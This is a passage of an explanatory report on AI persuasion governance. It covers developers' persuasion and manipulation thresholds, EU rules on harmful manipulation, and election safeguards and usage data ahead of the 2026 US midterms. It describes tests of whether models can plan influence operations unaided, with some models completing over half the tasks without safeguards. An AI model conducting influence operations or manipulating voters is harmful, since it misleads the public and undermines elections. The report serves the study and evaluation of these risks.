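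There is little evidence of what these public versions achieve. Dollman's analysis of the website had no control group. Rand gave no results for the Bluesky bots, and the experiments are a poor guide to how well they work. In *Just the Facts*, a single written message achieved most of a full dialogue's effect, but participants had first explained their own reasons in private. On Bluesky, someone else may have tagged the bot, and the person who wrote the post would have to back down in public. Other readers also see the reply, and they may be easier to persuade because they have less to defend. The team could measure the bot's effect by having it answer a random selection of the posts in which users tag it.

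The Anti-Defamation League, which campaigns against antisemitism, published the study by Rabb and colleagues on its website. This brings the method to the attention of people who might want to use it, but publishing the study is not the same as deploying the method.

### What has followed from a developer's score

The table compares OpenAI's former strict rule about persuasion scores with the company's later approach and with the approaches of Google and Anthropic.

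| Developer | Result | What the company says would follow |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, until April 2025 | "High" after safeguards | No release |
| OpenAI, until April 2025 | "Critical" after safeguards | No further development |
| OpenAI, since April 2025 | No persuasion threshold | Usage rules and investigations of misuse apply whatever the score |
| Google | Alert threshold for manipulation | Google assesses how close the model is to the critical level and plans a response |
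| Google | Critical level for manipulation | No public release unless Google judges the remaining risk acceptable |
| Anthropic, 2026 tests of influence operations | No threshold given | Improvements "as needed" |

None of the results described so far was high enough to block a release under these rules. OpenAI's models reached "medium", the highest rating that still allowed release, and Gemini 3 Pro stayed below Google's alert threshold.

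OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) rates deep research, a tool that browses the web and writes long reports with citations, as "medium" in all four tracked categories. OpenAI says it strengthened its safeguards in response to these ratings and to its models' growing reasoning ability. It trained the models to refuse some political persuasion tasks, began monitoring for persuasion risks and did more to investigate suspected influence operations.

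This is the clearest case of an internal persuasion rating leading to a restriction, because OpenAI itself makes the connection. But it gives a single explanation for all the safeguards, so it is unclear whether the persuasion rating alone would have led to the restriction. The refusals also seem to have been narrow, since GPT-5 argued one side of a policy question every time Chen, Kalla and Le later told it to.

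OpenAI kept deep research's rating at "medium" partly because of how the product worked. Deep research wrote "impressive structured arguments", but it was slow and expensive, and users could run it only a limited number of times, so anyone planning mass persuasion would probably choose something cheaper. That is a sensible reason to worry less about this one product, but it is little evidence of how persuasive the model was, and costs and usage limits can change quickly.

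Unless more evidence emerges, OpenAI's decision in February 2025 to keep deep research out of its API should not count as a case of a persuasion test holding back a release. OpenAI's paper on the tool suggested that the decision was connected with its work on persuasion, but the company then said that the wording was wrong and the two matters were separate, according to a correction in TechCrunch's *Why OpenAI isn't bringing deep research to its API just yet*. The Decoder's *OpenAI expands API access to deep research models* reports that OpenAI later made the models available to API customers.

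OpenAI had also become dissatisfied with its tests. It wrote in the system card that real persuasion risks depend on how content is personalized, how widely it spreads and how people encounter it over time. The influence operations it had caught often relied on repeated exposure or emotional reliance, and games such as MakeMePay measure neither. The company said it was reconsidering its approach, and two months later it dropped persuasion as a tracked category. That reconsideration may well have led to the decision, but OpenAI's stated reason was that persuasion did not meet its new criteria. OpenAI safety researcher Sandhini Agarwal told Axios that the framework was for catastrophic risks and was "not the be-all, end-all of safety at OpenAI".

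Anthropic has tested models on a related ability, planning and running an influence operation without human help. *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports that the company's latest models refused nearly every task when their safeguards were in place. Without safeguards, only Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7, of the models tested, completed more than half of the tasks. Anthropic judged that even these two would need substantial human direction in practice. The company does not say what result would have led it to delay a model's release.

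### Harmful manipulation under European law

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, with additional duties for models that could pose a "systemic risk". The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) is a voluntary guide to meeting these duties. If a company signs it, the European Commission will focus its enforcement on whether the company follows the code, but following the code does not conclusively prove that the company complies with the law.

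The code's safety chapter names four risks that a provider must always assess, according to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University: harmful manipulation, weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. For each risk, the provider estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, and decides whether that is acceptable. If it is not, the provider adds safeguards and repeats the assessment until the risk is acceptable. A company that signs the code therefore has to assess manipulation for European regulators even if it leaves persuasion out of its own framework, as OpenAI did.

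Academic studies can provide part of the evidence for such an assessment, along with tested methods, estimates of how quickly effects fade, and results on what makes models more persuasive. For example, knowing that a model becomes more persuasive but less accurate when it fills its responses with facts can help a provider decide what to test.

Academic studies are unlikely to be enough on their own, because the provider has to assess its own model and academics usually test models that are already on sale. Results for an older model may not apply to a new one, as the two versions of GPT-4o showed. Most academic studies also measure how far opinions move rather than how much harm a model could do. The experiments by Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind come closer to measuring harm because they examine manipulative tactics and what people do with their money, but they still fall well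 short of measuring severe harm.

Academic work could be more useful after release, because the code expects providers to keep assessing risks throughout a model's life. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports that in July 2026 the Commission's AI Office and companies that had signed the code discussed how data on real-world use could support this monitoring. Such data could show how often people have persuasive conversations with chatbots without being paid to, but outside researchers would need the companies to share it.

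The AI Act also bans certain manipulative practices. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the ban applies even if nobody intended to manipulate, but only when several demanding conditions are all met. A change of a few points in a survey would be far from enough to prove a violation.

### Developers' rules for the 2026 midterms

Before the American midterm elections in November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both published their election safeguards. Many of these safeguards concern accurate information. Both used data from Democracy Works, a nonpartisan organization, to answer questions about where and how to vote. OpenAI also added live vote counts from the Associated Press and made images of election interference look like cartoons, so people would be less likely to mistake them for photographs.

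The measure closest to the persuasion experiments is OpenAI's ban on "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. The company also refused political advertising. *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) says campaigns may still use OpenAI's tools for internal briefings, translation and everyday writing. Bernard points out that this is looser than OpenAI's formal policy, which prohibits any use for political campaigning.

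OpenAI announced restrictions on campaigning in April 2025, so the large studies published in *Science* and *Nature* that December cannot have prompted them. The studies may have given OpenAI a reason to keep the restrictions, but the company does not mention the studies in its election statement.

Anthropic, by contrast, treated writing campaign content as legitimate when it tested Claude on 600 election requests, half of them harmful and half legitimate. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 99.8%, which is about one mistake. In longer simulated conversations with people trying to run influence operations, Opus responded appropriately 94% of the time and Sonnet 90%.

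A further test measured whether Claude treats opposing political views equally, and the two models scored 95% and 96%. Like the tests of misuse, it scores what the model writes, not whether anyone changes their mind. A model could do very well on all of these tests and still be highly persuasive when a user legitimately asks for a campaign speech. According to Bernard, both companies' tests of political bias also penalize a model for declining to discuss certain political topics. A developer that trained a model to refuse more political requests could therefore reduce the risk of persuasion but get a worse score for bias.

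Other companies had published less when Bernard compared them in June 2026. Google described its watermarks for AI-generated media but gave no specific rules to stop Gemini from producing deceptive election content. Meta's election statement did not cover safeguards for its chatbot. xAI had no clear election policy, and its model would readily endorse candidates.

### How people used Claude before the election

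Anthropic's October figures on how rarely people ask Claude for voting advice come from its *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026). In a one-week sample of 250,000 American conversations, about 25 (0.01%) included such requests and about 5 (0.002%) included requests that broke the company's election rules. Both rates are imprecise because the counts are so small. The rate of rule-breaking is also a poor measure of possible harm, since one person running an influence operation could use a few conversations to write posts that thousands of people read. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic says it disrupted influence operations, among other misuse, between December 2025 and August 2026.

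About one in 50 election conversations included a request for a voting recommendation. Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, an outside analysis of Anthropic's usage data, similarly found that 3% of political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation. It also found that the share of political conversations rose by about 20% in states with primary elections in May.

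The rise in November was far larger. On Election Day, about 10% of American conversations with Claude touched on politics and more than 5% were about elections or voting, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026). That second share was about ten times the 0.51% in the October sample, though Election Day, when interest peaks, is not typical of a campaign. Most people still wanted information, such as how to register or where a candidate stood on an issue.

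People were much more likely to ask for help deciding how to vote in low-profile contests, such as judicial races and ballot measures. Voters tend to know little about these contests, which may make them easier to persuade, as in the experiment on the Massachusetts ballot measure. The chatbot in that experiment had instructions to persuade, while an ordinary assistant is supposed to be balanced and so probably has less influence. Usage data alone cannot show how much less, because nobody knows how the people who asked Claude would have voted without it.
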